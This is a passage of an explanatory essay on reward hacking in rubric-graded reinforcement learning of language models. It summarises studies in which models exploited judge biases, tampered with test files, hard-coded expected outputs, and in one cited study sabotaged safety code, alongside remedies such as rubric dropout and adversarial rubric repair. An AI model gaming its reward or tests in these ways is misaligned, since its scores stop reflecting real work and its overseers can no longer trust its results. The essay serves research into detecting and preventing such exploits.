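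A policy can learn to satisfy a rubric it never sees, because the scores carry information about the criteria. Suppose eight of sixteen answers to a prompt end with a disclaimer and score 0.05 more on average than the others. The update then makes disclaimers more likely. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that general criteria such as "well-organized" appear in the rubrics for many prompts. Once the policy finds an easy way to meet one, such as opening every answer with a bulleted list, training reinforces it on all those prompts.

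The policy can also learn preferences that nobody wrote down. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the judge's scores tends to cancel out over many answers, but bias doesn't. If the judge gives higher scores to long answers, flattery or assurances that the answer is correct, the policy gets a consistent reward for producing them. An IMO contestant has little chance to learn a particular coordinator's preferences.

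### Strange answers

A coordinator who gets a bizarre script can ask the problem captain, and a team leader can dispute the result. Few scripts need this, but in training, strange answers become more common if they score well. Coordinators would also soon notice if fifty contestants ended their proofs with the same irrelevant paragraph, whereas a verifier usually scores each answer separately and so can't detect the repetition.

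A policy also has no team leader to appeal on its behalf. When a valid but unusual proof gets too few marks, the policy may write fewer proofs like it.

Developers can add a penalty for misconduct they can detect. As one remedy, Khalifa and colleagues deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward when the model had cheated. Every deduction brought cheating below 20%, the larger ones worked better, and the model kept improving at the puzzle. Telling the model in the prompt not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but the stricter version of the instruction reduced the model's honest success rate to zero.

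The cheats were easy to detect here because they always involved changing something in the files that the model should have left alone. No check that simple exists for a medical answer that mentions a topic without explaining it.

### Habits that spread to other tasks

A student who hunts for marks in olympiads can limit the habit to olympiads. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the habit also stays limited to one task in models. After the puzzle training, they gave three models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard test, and showed them up to three of the test cases for each problem. They used another model to identify solutions that just copied the expected outputs of those cases. Its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with human judgments.

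Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after the imitation stage and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models cheated in a new way, by hard-coding answers, whereas in the puzzles they had mostly learned to tamper with the test. The researchers conclude that the models carried over a general tendency to exploit the reward. Deducting points for cheating on the puzzles also reduced cheating here, from 38% to 15% for Qwen2.5-7B.

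It is less clear whether such training also causes worse behaviour outside programming. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found milder effects. Its reward-hacking models showed some misaligned behaviours but scored 0% on the main misalignment test, as did the comparison models.

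All this evidence comes from models that cheated on code. It doesn't show that a policy which pads its medical answers will start tampering with tests. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether reward hacking spreads this way outside programming. But a developer has more reason than an examiner to worry about small exploits, because the trained model will go on to do other work.

### Dropping criteria at random

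Exam boards set new questions every year, partly so that students can't prepare for just one paper. Yang, Guo and colleagues vary the rubric for a similar reason. At each training step, their program drops a random share of each rubric's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest, keeping at least three. It marks all sixteen answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so the answers remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

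They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also marked the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks. Sonnet is a stronger judge, but it costs about 20 times as much, too much to mark every training answer. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest model on the medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%.

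The table gives the stronger judge's average score, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score each model reached, and mainly slowed the later decline without stopping it. In science, the 8B model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

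These figures come from single runs, except for the 4B medical model, which the researchers trained twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, no better than without dropout. The medical gains of one to three points could therefore be chance, but the 8B model's science gains of six or seven points are less likely to be.

It isn't obvious why dropout should work, since it doesn't change the average reward for a trick. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria and a trick satisfies one of them. With the full rubric, the trick always adds 0.1 to the reward. If the program keeps five criteria at random, the trick adds 0.2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is still 0.1 on average. A student who understood this would use the trick either way. Dropout also gives the policy no new criteria, whereas a new exam paper gives students new questions.

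The researchers suggest that dropout helps by adding noise to the training signal. The noise is greatest for answers that owe their advantage to a single criterion, so the policy may learn isolated tricks more slowly than broad improvements. They present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when several cover the same requirement. If three criteria do so and the program drops each independently half the time, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six reported comparisons, but 1.1 points lower in an earlier pair of 4B medical runs.

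### Rewriting criteria that are too easy to meet

Rewriting some criteria would be better than dropping them half the time. One RubricHub prompt in the dropout experiments is a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its 16 criteria include requirements to use the exact phrase "ligament laxity", to give two medical names for the injury at least twice each, and to include a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Another requires a brief, direct statement of the age range.

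Under USEMO's rule that naming a theorem earns no marks, the required phrase would earn none either. The criterion could instead require an explanation of how a loose ligament lets the bone slip, if the parent needs an explanation at all.

Wording a criterion better doesn't help if the marker passes answers that don't meet it. *MetaRubric* by Fan and Yoon gives an example of such vacuous credit. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit.

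In a test of how common vacuous credit is, GPT-5.5 deleted whatever the criterion required from 1,000 answers that had earned credit. Both graders still gave credit to most of the edited answers, GPT-4o-mini to 82.0% and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%.

In their remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts, so an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.1 for that criterion. After each stage of training, the program gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. A language model also rewrites vague criteria based on the policy's latest answers. Each rewrite must keep the original meaning and make the judge agree more closely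 with a reference panel on separate answers. On HealthBench, this rewriting changed 45% of the criteria.

The table compares results on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research. Ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, both used a fixed judge.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
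| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

Leaving out the division achieved most of the gains over GRPO with no change to the rubric. On HealthBench-Hard, Dr. GRPO even slightly beat MetaRubric for Qwen3-4B, 13.3 to 13.0. Each configuration had only one run.

The final rubric helped little by itself. When Fan and Yoon used it to train a new Qwen3-4B from the start, the HealthBench-Hard score rose only from 8.8 to 9.0. They think the sequence of changes matters, because a rubric fitted to a policy's late mistakes may not suit a policy that is just starting training. An earlier method, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), also adapts the rubric to the policy, but does so by adding new criteria during training. In its mathematical analysis, the possible error in each update grows with the total weight of the criteria missing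 from the rubric.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms the defect. For example, if the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, the first model can add that Paris is in Asia. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

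The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The repaired rubrics were barely longer than before, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more criteria.

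As training rewards, they gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. They led in every comparison that corrected for length or style, which suggests that the policies weren't just writing longer answers. But this evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't measure reward hacking during training.

Chen tests his draft schemes on finished scripts, which already contain any tricks the contestants used. An attacker model can only generate tricks that a policy might try, and the policy may learn a different one hundreds of training steps later. A developer could keep repairing the scheme during training, starting from the policy's own high-scoring answers.
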